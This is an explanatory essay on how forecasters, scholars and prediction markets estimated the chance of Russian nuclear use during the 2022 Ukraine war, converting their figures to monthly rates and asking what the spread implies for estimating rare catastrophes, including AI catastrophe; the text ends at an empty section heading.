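# What the 2022 nuclear escalation forecasts reveal about estimating rare catastrophes

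## The nuclear threats of 2022 and how people put probabilities on them

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Over the following months, Russian leaders repeatedly hinted that they might use nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies, nuclear scholars, experienced forecasters, bettors and investment analysts tried to estimate how likely that was. Most considered nuclear use, which here means the hostile detonation of at least one nuclear weapon. Some considered nuclear war, meaning nuclear fighting that spreads beyond a first use in Ukraine, usually between Russia and NATO.

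In the autumn of 2022, within weeks of one another, informed people gave estimates of the nuclear risk that ranged from a few per cent to 50 per cent. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor who has spent his career studying nuclear weapons, put it at 10 to 20 per cent in KALW's *How likely is a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine?* (2022). Russia then used no nuclear weapon. This outcome doesn't settle which forecasts were right, because an event with a 50 per cent chance fails to happen half the time. It is also unclear whether the forecasters were all answering the same question.

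### From the invasion to the withdrawal from Kherson

In *One year of nuclear rhetoric and escalation management in Russia's war*, Horovitz and Arndt (2023) collected more than 160 nuclear-related statements and actions from Moscow and Western capitals. They coded a step as "escalatory" if it contained at least an implicit threat of nuclear use, and as a "warning" if it made a vaguer allusion.

The threats began when President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine and promised consequences "never seen" in history for anyone who got in Russia's way. On 27 February he ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert". The order proved less serious than it sounded. The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the next day that it meant more personnel, and on 8 March the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, said that Russia's nuclear posture had not changed. By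 the summer Russian officials were mostly playing down the subject, and in August Shoigu said Russia had no military need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

In September Ukrainian forces drove the Russians back in the north-east, and on 21 September Putin announced the mobilisation of 300,000 more troops. In the same speech he vowed to use "all weapon systems available to us" against a threat to Russia's territorial integrity, and said he was not bluffing. Nine days later he declared four partly occupied Ukrainian provinces (Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhia) to be Russian. The vow and the annexation were alarming together because Moscow now regarded the land Ukraine was retaking as Russian territory, which Putin had just promised to defend by every means.

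Clark, Lawlor and Stepanenko, however, found no new red line in Putin's speech and no direct threat of the kind they would expect before a nuclear strike. Their *Special Report*, written for the Institute for the Study of War on the day of the annexation, also noted that Ukraine had arguably already crossed Russia's stated red lines, with reported raids into Russia's Belgorod region and strikes on occupied Crimea, and that no nuclear response had followed. On 6 October President Biden spoke of the "prospect of Armageddon", but a day later US officials stressed that they saw no sign of an imminent strike.

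On 23 October Shoigu, on Putin's orders, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to allege that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The American and British defence ministers warned him not to use the story as a pretext for escalation. According to *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022), International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited three Ukrainian sites from 31 October and reported on 3 November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Between those dates, American news outlets learned of a US intelligence assessment that senior Russian officials had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons. Putin had not taken part in those discussions, and according to Bugos, the Biden administration was divided over whether they showed real intent.

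American officials had told reporters that they were especially worried about a collapse of Russia's army in southern Ukraine. On 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from the city of Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since February, and Ukrainian troops entered it two days later. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and its threats had already begun to fade. Of the 13 Russian steps that Horovitz and Arndt coded as escalatory, eight fell between 20 September and 24 October. Their list runs to January 2023 and includes none after 24 October, although milder warnings continued.

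US and Russian officials disagree about why the threats stopped. On 3 December the US diplomat Victoria Nuland credited American warnings, saying that once Washington had explained the consequences, Putin "decided to do something different", namely to bomb Ukraine's power grid. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, answered the same day that nobody in Russia had been planning a nuclear strike. Both accounts fit what happened, but Nuland's implies a much higher probability of a nuclear strike in October than Zakharova's does.

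### Tactical nuclear weapons

Most of the worry concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield and have a shorter range and usually a lower yield than strategic weapons. Russia had about 2,000 of them. Strategic weapons, the kind carried on intercontinental missiles, are for destroying cities. Experts disagree about exactly where to divide the two categories. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to a thousand tons of TNT. KSL's *US believes it's unlikely Putin will use a nuclear weapon*, a CNN report from late September 2022, gives 10 to 100 kilotons for tactical warheads and 500 to 800 for strategic ones. RUSI's *What is a tactical nuclear weapon* (2022), a short comment from the London defence institute, gives one to 30 kilotons for tactical weapons and prefers the name "low yield", because nobody could confine the consequences of nuclear use to the tactical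 level. Weapons at the top of that range would still be about twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which was about 15 kilotons.

Most experts doubted that a tactical nuclear weapon would have helped Russia, mainly because the blast would cover too little of the front. Michael Frankel, a physicist formerly at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, worked through the case for Defense One's *A Russian Tactical Nuke Wouldn’t Confer Much Battlefield Advantage, Experts Say* (2022). A five-kiloton blast kills reliably out to perhaps 1 or 1.5 kilometres, and beyond that soldiers and heavy equipment have a good chance of surviving. An advancing front might be 20 or 30 kilometres long, so one weapon would cover about a tenth of it, and Ukrainian troops were not bunched together.

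Clark and colleagues thought the most likely targets were command centres and transport hubs, or large bodies of troops near the front. They judged that a single nuclear weapon would not be decisive against either, so Russia would have needed several. But each additional weapon would have raised the odds of a conventional NATO attack on Russian forces. Russian doctrine also calls for armoured units to advance immediately through the gap that nuclear strikes open in the enemy's line. In autumn 2022 the Russian army, made up of depleted regulars, mercenaries and men with less than a week of training, could hardly mount an ordinary offensive, let alone one across contaminated ground. On this analysis, nuclear strikes would at best have frozen the front where it was. Fallout might also have drifted into Russia, and Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation warned that the Cold War models for predicting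 such effects could be badly misleading, for instance about rain washing radioactive debris out of the air.

All this concerns battlefield use, but Bunn thought the weapon's main use would be to cause fear. Putin might hope to frighten Ukraine into accepting his terms, or the West into dropping its support. The numbers are different for an attack on a city. Defense One used an online blast calculator to estimate that a 20-kiloton weapon would kill more than 31,000 people in Kyiv within a day. Clark and colleagues thought using the weapon for terror was very unlikely to work, and was a kind of gamble that Putin had historically refused. That last point is weaker than the rest, because he had gambled on taking Kyiv seven months earlier.

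The military argument supports a low probability, but how strongly depends on whether Putin saw things as Western analysts did, and they knew rather little about that. RUSI's *Russia's Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons and Its Views of Limited Nuclear War* infers from Russian policy that Moscow keeps these weapons for larger wars, so use in Ukraine was unlikely unless Russian forces were routed. Clark and colleagues believed that formal doctrine clearly did not guide Putin, and said they could not forecast the point at which he would decide to strike.

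### What a probability means when an event happens once or never

The frequency interpretation defines probability as the share of cases in which something occurs. A die has a one in six chance of landing on four because about a sixth of the rolls will be fours if you roll it many times. But a coin tossed only once lands heads in either all of its tosses or none of them, whatever its bias, so a strict frequentist has to give heads a probability of one or zero. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the main responses. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. By that standard, the probability that Putin would use a nuclear weapon in 2022 had no meaning either.

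Forecasters can try to estimate an event's probability from its frequency in a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble it. But the autumn of 2022 belongs to several classes, including nuclear crises, wars that a nuclear power was losing, and years since 1945, and the frequency differs between them.

Most forecasters instead mean a degree of belief by a probability, and this is usually defined in terms of a bet. Someone who says 10 per cent considers ten cents a fair price at which to buy or sell a contract that pays one dollar if Russia uses a nuclear weapon by a stated date. The definition uses the price a person considers fair because their actual betting may not reflect their belief. People may refuse to bet, or their opinion may be so vague that they would sell only for much more than they would pay to buy. Some events would also make the winnings useless. Before the solar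 eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

Degrees of belief are personal, but one person's must be consistent with each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 per cent to nuclear use in Ukraine and 8 per cent to a nuclear war growing out of such use. She should then be willing to sell, for five cents, a contract that pays a dollar if nuclear weapons are used there, and to buy, for eight cents, a contract that pays a dollar if the war happens. She loses three cents if there is no nuclear use, and also if there is war, because the two dollar payments cancel out. If there is use without war, she loses a further dollar. She loses in every case because the war cannot happen without the use. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and none can be made against a forecaster whose probabilities follow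 the rules of probability.

The rules of probability constrain only how one person's numbers relate to each other, so a forecaster at 3 per cent and another at 50 per cent can both be consistent. Philosophers disagree about whether either has made a mistake. On the most permissive view, rationality requires only consistency and a proper response to new information. On the strictest view, a given body of evidence supports exactly one probability, so either the two forecasters have different evidence or at least one of them has misjudged it. Anyone who asks which of the 2022 forecasts was better is leaning towards the strict view. Secret intelligence makes that question harder to answer, because outsiders cannot check whether the forecasters had the same evidence.

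Decades earlier, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent distinguished in *Words of Estimative Probability* between what an analyst does not know and what nobody can know yet. An analyst may be unsure whether an airfield in a reconnaissance photograph is military, but somebody knows. If the question is whether a foreign government will lengthen the runway, there may be no answer yet, because the government may not have decided. Much of the uncertainty in 2022 was of this second kind. Even a spy with access to every discussion in the Kremlin could have been unable to tell how those discussions would end. The CNN report carried by KSL attributes officials' heightened sense of danger mainly to Putin's rhetoric and to guesses about his state of mind, not to hard intelligence of any plan.

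Kent also found that people could agree on a phrase while disagreeing about the odds it implied. In 1951 his office called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When an official asked what odds he had meant, Kent startled him by saying about 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Ordinary readers also interpret such phrases differently. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which interpretations of "real possibility" covered roughly the same range.

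US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale for expressing probability in words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees them, ties seven sets of terms to percentage ranges, including "almost no chance" (1 to 5%), "very unlikely" (5 to 20%), "unlikely" (20 to 45%) and "roughly even chance" (45 to 55%). The forecasts of autumn 2022 spanned all four ranges. "Probable" begins at 55%, so when officials indicated that September that a Russian strike was "not probable", the phrase, taken literally, was consistent with both the lowest and the highest forecasts.

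### The kinds of forecaster

An intelligence estimate is a judgement that government analysts reach partly from secret sources, usually after several agencies have argued over the wording. Outsiders tend to see it late or through leaks.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of US intelligence, opened to the public in 2011. According to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021), thousands of amateurs answered about 500 questions over four years, such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile by a given date. Five teams started, and after two years only Good Judgment, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, remained. Strictly, the term applies only to people Good Judgment has designated as superforecasters.

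A forecasting platform is a website that collects probabilities from its users, combines them and scores them once the outcome is known. Its users don't bet real money. In a prediction market, people use real money to trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A price of seven cents for a contract that pays one dollar suggests a probability of 7 per cent, provided that only traders' beliefs about the event affect the price.

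People from these groups, or from similar ones, now give probabilities for AI catastrophe, meaning a disaster caused by AI that kills a specified large share of humanity. Their estimates vary as widely as the nuclear ones and also concern something without precedent. In some respects the AI estimates have a weaker basis, because nuclear weapons have killed people in war twice, both times in 1945, and many of the 2022 forecasts had deadlines that have since passed. Informed people disagreed widely about what one government would do with a familiar weapon, which raises the question of how much weight anyone can put on a probability of AI catastrophe.

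## The estimates of nuclear use, compared on one scale

In 2022, some forecasters estimated the chance of nuclear use within a month, others within a year or by the end of 2022, and a few named no period. An event is more likely to happen in a longer period, so someone who says 16 per cent for the coming year may be less worried than someone who says 7 per cent for the next three months.

Commentators often quoted the numbers without the time periods they covered. The October 2022 Brookings commentary *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* lists high estimates of 10 to 20 per cent, 16.8 per cent and 20 to 25 per cent. It suggests that some analysts inflated their figures to push governments to act, and that the differences may reflect which scenario each analyst had in mind. Some of that is probably true, but most of the groups that did state a time period disagreed much less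 than their headline numbers imply.

### The monthly rate

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is the same every month, and call it r. The chance of getting through one month without nuclear use is then 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T months is (1 − r)^T. A forecaster who gives a probability p to nuclear use within T months gives 1 − p to getting through all of them. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the monthly rate:

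r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

Samotsvety (2022), a small team of forecasters with a published track record, gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. That leaves an 84 per cent chance of twelve months without use. The twelfth root of 0.84 is about 0.986, so the monthly rate is about 1.4 per cent. Dividing 16 by 12 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut is accurate only when the probability is small. For example, a 50 per cent chance over two months is a monthly rate of 29 per cent, but division would give 25.

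The monthly rate is only a common unit, and projecting it far ahead can mislead. Nobody thought the danger was constant, because it depended on the fighting and on Putin's mood, which both changed from week to week. The Swift Centre, which publishes forecasts by a panel that includes superforecasters and people from finance, made this point about its own number in UnHerd (2022). Its panel gave a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use over a little more than six months. If the danger stayed at that level, the world would have less than a 20 per cent chance of getting through any given decade without a nuclear explosion. The world had just got through more than seven decades, so the forecast implied that this half-year was far more dangerous than usual.

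### The spring estimates

One of the first estimates came from Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster in the strict sense. In *Could Russia use nuclear weapons?* (2022), posted on 2 March, six days after the invasion, he wrote that the chance was small "but higher than it should be". Brookings reports that he gave a 4 per cent chance of at least one death from nuclear use by 1 July.

De Neufville explained his estimate of one in 25 (4 per cent) on 27 April in an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022). He had earlier put the risk in normal times at about 0.4 per cent a year and treated that as a floor. The war clearly raised the risk, but he had no good comparison for estimating by how much. A friend whose forecasting he admired thought it might be 20 per cent, which seemed far too high to him, while 1 per cent seemed too low. One in 25 "felt right". By the time of the interview he thought that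 estimate had been too high, mainly because he had learned that Russia's procedures for releasing a tactical nuclear weapon would make it harder than he had assumed for Putin to order a strike. He lowered it to "maybe 1%" but didn't say over what period.

In the same interview, Clay Graubard, a co-founder of the forecasting website Global Guessing, recalled that in March he had given a 2 per cent chance to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine during roughly the first month of the war. He gave 12.5 per cent if the war lasted a year or more, and said he could be persuaded to go down to 8 per cent or could go higher. He disliked questions with a fixed deadline because, he argued, the timing of an escalation depends on inside information about how governments make decisions, and on so many intermediate steps that a forecaster can't sensibly say when they would occur. He preferred to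 ask whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon before a peace deal or the fall of Kyiv.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, instead gave all its questions the same deadline. It recruited 13 "Pro Forecasters", most of whom had scores in the top 2 per cent of its users and at least 75 resolved questions. They forecast privately, explained their reasoning in comments and met twice by video. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports their median forecasts as of 24 March, which were 2 per cent for a Russian nuclear weapon killing anyone outside Russia before 2023 and 1 per cent or less for any nuclear weapon going off in Ukraine. They reasoned that NATO was taking care not to provoke Russia, and that a tactical strike could bring NATO into the war, which Russia badly wanted to avoid. They were unsure about Putin's state of mind.

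De Neufville's 4 per cent and the Pro Forecasters' 2 per cent concern almost the same event, but his forecast covers four months and theirs covers more than nine. Converting them to monthly rates of 1.0 per cent and 0.2 per cent widens the gap from a factor of two to about five. The three weeks between the forecasts may account for some of it. In early March people were still seriously discussing a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine, and both de Neufville and Graubard later cited the new hotline between the American and Russian militaries as somewhat reassuring.

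### The autumn estimates

In the first days of October, Matthew Bunn estimated the probability of nuclear use at 10 to 20 per cent but did not say by when. He told KALW that such a probability would be low for most things in life but was "intolerably high" for nuclear weapons.

Samotsvety published its forecast at about the same time. Seven members answered separately, and the team combined their answers into estimates of 5.3 per cent for the next month and 16 per cent for the next year. Nuño Sempere, who wrote the post, also reported that an unnamed former senior US official had told him there was a 20 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of 2022. Sempere had thought this too high, but by October he considered it reasonable and regretted not having deferred to the official.

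Samotsvety also collected forecasts from elsewhere, including one from ordinary users of Metaculus, who gave a 7 per cent chance that at least one nuclear weapon would go off in Ukraine before 2023. A reader commented on Samotsvety's post that a contract on Russian offensive nuclear use in 2022 was trading at six cents on the dollar on Polymarket, a prediction market, which implies a 6 per cent chance if taken at face value.

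The Swift Centre's panel estimated the probability that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in Europe "as an act of hostility" before 30 April 2023. The median was 9 per cent, with individual answers from about 5 to 20 per cent. The panel answered the same question about three weeks later, and Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* gives the new figure as 4 per cent, or 4.3 before rounding.

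INFER, a forecasting platform funded largely by the US government, asked about one month at a time. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022) records the forecasts, starting with 7.7 per cent for the month from 6 October. A nuclear test would also have counted.

Good Judgment also runs Good Judgment Open, a public platform where anyone can forecast. The platform asked about Russian nuclear detonations several times with different deadlines. *Before 5 August 2022, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022) opened in the second week of the war. *Before 1 April 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022) followed in the autumn, and the crowd's final forecast was 0.49 per cent. *Before 1 October 2023, will Russia detonate a nuclear device* (2022), asked for *The Economist* that same autumn, had a final forecast of 1.22 per cent.

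The estimates below start with those for nuclear use alone, followed by those that count nuclear tests, and then those for a wider nuclear war.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Time window | Probability | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Neufville | 2 March 2022 | Nuclear use that kills at least one person | To 1 July 2022 (4 months) | 4% | 1.0% |
| Graubard, on 80,000 Hours | March 2022 | Tactical nuclear weapon used in Ukraine | About 1 month | 2% | 2% |
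| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March 2022 | Russian nuclear weapon kills someone outside Russia | To end of 2022 (9 months) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March 2022 | Any nuclear weapon detonated in Ukraine | To end of 2022 (9 months) | 1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Graubard, on 80,000 Hours | 27 April 2022 | Russian nuclear use during the war | A year or more | 12.5% | 1.1% or less |
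| Former US official, in Samotsvety | Before October 2022 | Russian nuclear use | To end of 2022 | 20% | 7% if given on 1 October |
| Bunn, in KALW | Early October 2022 | Russian nuclear use | None stated | 10–20% | Unknown |
| Samotsvety | Early October 2022 | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine | 1 month | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Samotsvety | Early October 2022 | Russian nuclear use in Ukraine | 12 months | 16% | 1.4% |
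| Metaculus users, in Samotsvety | Early October 2022 | Any nuclear weapon detonated in Ukraine | To end of 2022 (3 months) | 7% | 2.4% |
| Polymarket, in Samotsvety | October 2022 | Offensive nuclear use by Russia | To end of 2022 (about 3 months) | 6% | 2.0% |
| Swift Centre, in UnHerd | October 2022 | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | To 30 April 2023 (6½ to 7 months) | 9% | 1.3–1.4% |
| Swift Centre | Late October 2022 | Hostile nuclear detonation in Europe | To 30 April 2023 (6 months) | 4.3% | 0.7% |
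| Good Judgment Open | At closing, 1 April 2023 | Russian detonation outside Russia | None left | 0.49% | Not comparable |
| Good Judgment Open | At closing, 1 October 2023 | Russian detonation in Ukraine | None left | 1.22% | Not comparable |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March 2022 | Any Russian detonation, tests included | To end of 2022 (9 months) | 11% | 1.3% |
| INFER, in RAND Forecasting Initiative | 6 October to 6 November 2022 | Russian nuclear test or use | 1 month | 7.7% | 7.7% |
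| Samotsvety | March 2022 | NATO–Russia nuclear exchange that kills at least one person | 1 month | 0.067% | 0.07% |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | 24 March 2022 | US and Russia each launch at least 100 warheads | To end of 2022 (9 months) | 0.35% | 0.04% |
| Samotsvety | Early October 2022 | Use in Ukraine within a month, nuclear war beyond it within another | Up to 2 months | 0.13% | 0.07–0.13% |
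| Samotsvety | Early October 2022 | Use in Ukraine within a year, nuclear war beyond it within another | Up to 2 years | 1.6% | 0.07–0.13% |
| Swift Centre | Late October 2022 | First use, then a US–Russia nuclear war that kills at least a million | Up to 9 months | About 0.2% | 0.02–0.04% |

The Good Judgment Open figures look far lower than the others because they date from the day each question closed. Russia had almost no time left to act, so a careful forecaster should have been near zero by then, whatever she had believed in October. Forecasters who had stopped updating probably account for part of the probability that remained. Metaculus' *Will at least one nuclear weapon be detonated in Ukraine before 2023?* also fell as its deadline approached, from 7 per cent in early October to 1 per cent at the close, the lowest answer the site then accepted. Its successor, Metaculus' *Will Russia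 detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine before 2024?* (2022), finished at 0.1 per cent. The fourteenfold gap between Metaculus' 7 per cent in October and Good Judgment Open's 0.49 per cent at the close may therefore not reflect any disagreement between the two groups of forecasters.

### Which disagreements disappear

Samotsvety's 16 per cent and the Swift Centre's 9 per cent imply almost the same monthly rate. Counted from 17 October, when UnHerd published the Swift forecast, both come to 1.4 per cent. The Swift Centre itself calculated 1.3 per cent per 30 days, which fits a window of about seven months and suggests that its panel answered around the start of October.

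Converting the forecasts to monthly rates also changes their order. Metaculus and Polymarket gave the lowest of these headline numbers, 7 and 6 per cent, but their forecasts covered only three months. Their monthly rates, 2.4 and 2.0 per cent, are higher than those from Samotsvety's yearly forecast and the Swift Centre's forecast.

Samotsvety's forecasters evidently expected the danger to fall after the first month. Their forecast for that month converts to 5.3 per cent a month, and their forecast for the year to 1.4. If the risk had stayed at 5.3 per cent every month, the total for the year would have been 48 per cent, three times what the team gave. A 5.3 per cent risk in the first month leaves about 1.1 per cent for each of the other eleven. The post prints all seven individual answers, and if they appear in the same order for both questions, every member expected the risk to fall, so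 the pattern doesn't come from the averaging. The most alarmed member gave 27 per cent for the first month and 38 per cent for the year, which means about 1.5 per cent a month after the first.

A risk of 5.3 per cent in October and 1.1 per cent in each of the next two months adds up to about 7.4 per cent by the end of the year, close to Metaculus's 7 and Polymarket's 6. If the risk stays at 1.1 per cent a month, the total reaches about 11 per cent by the end of April, not far from the Swift Centre's 9. So the four sources' headline numbers, which range from 5.3 to 16 per cent, could all reflect roughly the same forecast of a dangerous few weeks followed by a less dangerous winter.

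There are reasons not to be too impressed by this agreement. Samotsvety and the Swift Centre had about two forecasters in common, according to a comment under Samotsvety's post. Metaculus's forecasts and Polymarket's prices were public, so the groups could see some of each other's numbers. The agreement also depends on a correction. Samotsvety originally published 8.6 per cent for the month and 23 per cent for the year, but changed both on 4 October after finding a mistake in how it had combined its forecasters' answers. The original numbers would have implied about 11 per cent by the end of 2022, well above Metaculus and Polymarket.

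Groups can also agree with one another while their own members disagree. The estimates of Samotsvety's seven members ranged from 0.1 to 27 per cent for the month and from 0.5 to 42 per cent for the year. They all answered the same questions at about the same time, so converting their estimates to a common scale cannot narrow these ranges.

Metaculus's users weren't consistent either. Samotsvety found that they gave a 12 per cent chance that a nuclear detonation other than a test would kill someone before 2024, and a 7 per cent chance that a deliberate detonation would kill someone by 2024. The second question leaves out accidents, but hardly anyone thought accidents made up almost half the risk. They also gave 7 per cent for a detonation in Ukraine in the last three months of 2022 alone, which would leave almost no risk for 2023. Different people probably answered each question, on different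 days. Since one site can give 7 and 12 per cent for nearly the same event, we can learn little from a gap of a few points between two sites.

### Which disagreements remain

The estimates rose between spring and autumn, whichever scale is used. In March the Metaculus Pro Forecasters gave 1 per cent or less to a detonation in Ukraine before 2023. In early October the site's users gave the same event 7 per cent, with only a third of the time left, so the monthly rate had risen at least twentyfold. Some of the rise may have come from comparing a selected group with an open crowd, but the war had also changed, as Russia was advancing in March and by October was losing territory it had just declared its own.

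The Swift Centre panel's estimate then fell from 9 to 4.3 per cent in about three weeks. The deadline was three weeks closer, but at a constant monthly rate this would have lowered the estimate only to about 8 per cent. The rest of the fall came from forecasters changing their minds. One pointed to the newly mobilised troops and the strikes on Ukraine's power grid and asked whether Putin looked like a man "out of conventional options". Several thought that an order from him might not be obeyed. The panel was still worried, though. The forecaster who had asked about conventional options also noted that Russia was moving civilians out of Kherson, and said that a detonation there was a remote possibility that needed watching.

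This decline is some evidence against the Brookings commentary's argument that estimates based on public behaviour rise and do not come back down. The commentary reasons that each new threat pushes them up, even if it repeats an old one, while the private diplomacy that reduces the danger stays out of sight. That may be true of the pundits' estimates, but the Swift Centre's panel halved its estimate in the same weeks that Russia was making its "dirty bomb" allegation. INFER's crowd also lowered its estimate, from about 8 per cent in its first month to 4 per cent in its second, although its estimate for the last period, which ran to 1 February, was 6 per cent.

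The former official's 20 per cent remains an outlier, but by how much depends on when he said it, which the post dates only as "previously". If he said it at the start of October, it implied a monthly rate of 7 per cent and was nearly three times Metaculus's probability for the same three months. If he said it in the middle of March, the monthly rate was about 2.3 per cent, which was high for March but no higher than the rate Metaculus's users forecast in October.

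### Tests, demonstrations and attacks

INFER's forecast has the highest monthly rate, 7.7 per cent, of the autumn forecasts with a known start and end, and it is the only one of them that counted nuclear tests. Many forecasters thought a test more likely than an attack, because Russia could use one to frighten people with less risk of NATO retaliation. In March the Metaculus Pro Forecasters put the chance of any Russian nuclear detonation, including a test, at 11 per cent, and the chance of one that killed someone outside Russia at 2 per cent. If fatal use made up the same share of INFER's 7.7 per cent, it would come to about 1.4 per cent for the month. The share was probably larger in October, when concern centred on the battlefield, so the calculation shows only that INFER's forecasters were not necessarily more worried about an attack than other forecasters were.

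INFER's number has another weakness. RAND Forecasting Initiative gives it as the final crowd forecast for a period that ended on 6 November, but it is best read as what people thought about the month ahead when they answered. The question asked about "the next month", and 129 people made only 182 forecasts during the period, so most answered once and didn't return. An up-to-date forecast for that same month should have been close to zero by 6 November, because almost no time was left.

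The other questions counted different events. One Good Judgment Open question counted any Russian detonation outside Russian territory or airspace. On 7 October, a week after the annexations, the site added that "Russian territory" meant the internationally recognised boundaries, since otherwise a strike on Kherson might not have counted. A warning shot over the open Black Sea would have counted under this question but not under one about detonations on Ukrainian soil, and it would have met de Neufville's test only if it killed someone. Some questions included every kind of detonation. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2024, will a nuclear device be detonated*, for example, counted tests, accidents, warnings and attacks anywhere in the world.

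Nuclear use is hard to define precisely. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that brought nuclear specialists and forecasters together in three workshops, gives an example. A state sets off a small nuclear weapon high above international waters and calls it a test. It has deployed no test equipment, and the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on some nearby enemy warships but hurts no one. Strategists could argue about whether that was a test, a demonstration or an attack, and the difference lies mostly in what the state intended. The study therefore counted every detonation outside the state's own territory as use, while acknowledging that this puts a blast over the Arctic in the same category as a strike on Kyiv.

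For the 2022 forecasts, the choice between "in Ukraine" and "in Europe" probably made little difference, because almost everyone expected a first strike to be in Ukraine. Counting nuclear tests as nuclear use could change the estimate by a factor of several.

### A wider nuclear war

The forecasts of nuclear war are much lower than those of nuclear use, and they concern events of very different sizes. Samotsvety's March forecast required one death in an exchange between NATO and Russia, while its October forecasts required nuclear conflict to spread beyond Ukraine. The Swift Centre asked about a war between the United States and Russia that killed at least a million people. The Metaculus Pro Forecasters considered a war in which each side launched at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies. As one would expect, the monthly rates roughly fall as the wars get larger, from about 0.1 per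 cent for any spread of nuclear fighting to between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent for the two largest wars.

Samotsvety's October estimates, 0.13 and 1.6 per cent, differ by a factor of twelve because they cover different lengths of time. The first allows a month for nuclear use in Ukraine and another month for the fighting to spread, while the second allows a year for each. Both convert to between 0.07 and 0.13 per cent a month, depending on how much of the second month or year is counted.

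The Swift Centre panel gave a 5 per cent chance that a war would kill a million people within 90 days of a first detonation. Multiplying this by the 4.3 per cent chance of that detonation gives about 0.2 per cent, which covers only wars that start with nuclear use in Europe. The panel put the chance of such a war without any first use at less than 0.1 per cent in any 90 days, but this could still be a fair share of the total. The Metaculus Pro Forecasters thought a full-scale war was most likely to begin with a false alarm or an accident, so much of the danger they saw had little to do with a decision to strike Ukraine. This helps explain why their 0.35 per cent for full-scale war is as much as a sixth of their 2 per cent for any fatal Russian use outside Russia.

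Metaculus's ordinary questions are of little use for estimating such small risks, because most of them didn't allow forecasts below 1 per cent. In late September, RyanBeck (2022) asked the site's users *Will a US nuclear weapon be detonated in Russia before 2023?*, and 196 of them ended at 1 per cent. They could have believed the risk was 1 per cent or a hundredth of that.

People also confused estimates of different events. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Graubard recalled that Samotsvety had given a 0.8 or 0.9 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on London in the first month or so of the war. Samotsvety's actual figure was about 0.01 per cent for the month. Graubard was probably remembering a yearly figure for any NATO–Russia exchange, since twelve times Samotsvety's monthly 0.067 per cent for that event is 0.8 per cent. The Brookings list also mixes events, placing a 16.8 per cent estimate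 of all-out nuclear war, which someone had calculated by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, next to Bunn's 10 to 20 per cent for the use of a single weapon. An estimate of 16.8 per cent for any nuclear use would have been unremarkable that October, but this one was for all-out war and was ten times Samotsvety's highest figure for any nuclear fighting beyond Ukraine.

### Estimates without a time window

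Bunn's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent can't go on the common scale because he gave no deadline. If he meant the rest of 2022, his monthly rate was between 3.5 and 7.2 per cent, above both Metaculus and Polymarket. If he meant the following year, it was between 0.9 and 1.8 per cent, with the 1.4 per cent from Samotsvety and the Swift Centre in the middle. If he meant a war that might last three years, it was between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent, which would put the Harvard specialist below the generalists. The choice of deadline changes his monthly rate by a factor of twelve, while his stated range changes it by a factor of only about two.

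The last reading may be the most natural one for someone in his field. In the Carnegie Endowment workshops, participants estimated how likely a crisis was to escalate from one level to the next. When they asked what period to consider, the organisers told them to use the duration of the crisis or conflict. The nuclear specialists found this familiar and intuitive, but the forecasters had expected a fixed period, because a platform can score a forecast only if the question closes on a known date. Specialists think about escalation as a sequence of events, so whether the army in the south collapses matters more to them than the date.

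Graubard's 12.5 per cent shows that a forecaster can think this way too, but he said roughly how long he expected the war to last, which limits his monthly rate to about 1.1 per cent at most. Bunn gave no time frame, and his listeners could reasonably have taken him to mean the next few weeks, since he was answering questions about a speech Putin had given days earlier. The US intelligence estimate of 50 per cent also had no time frame, and it applied only if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops in Kherson.

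## The US estimate of 50 per cent and what it was conditional on

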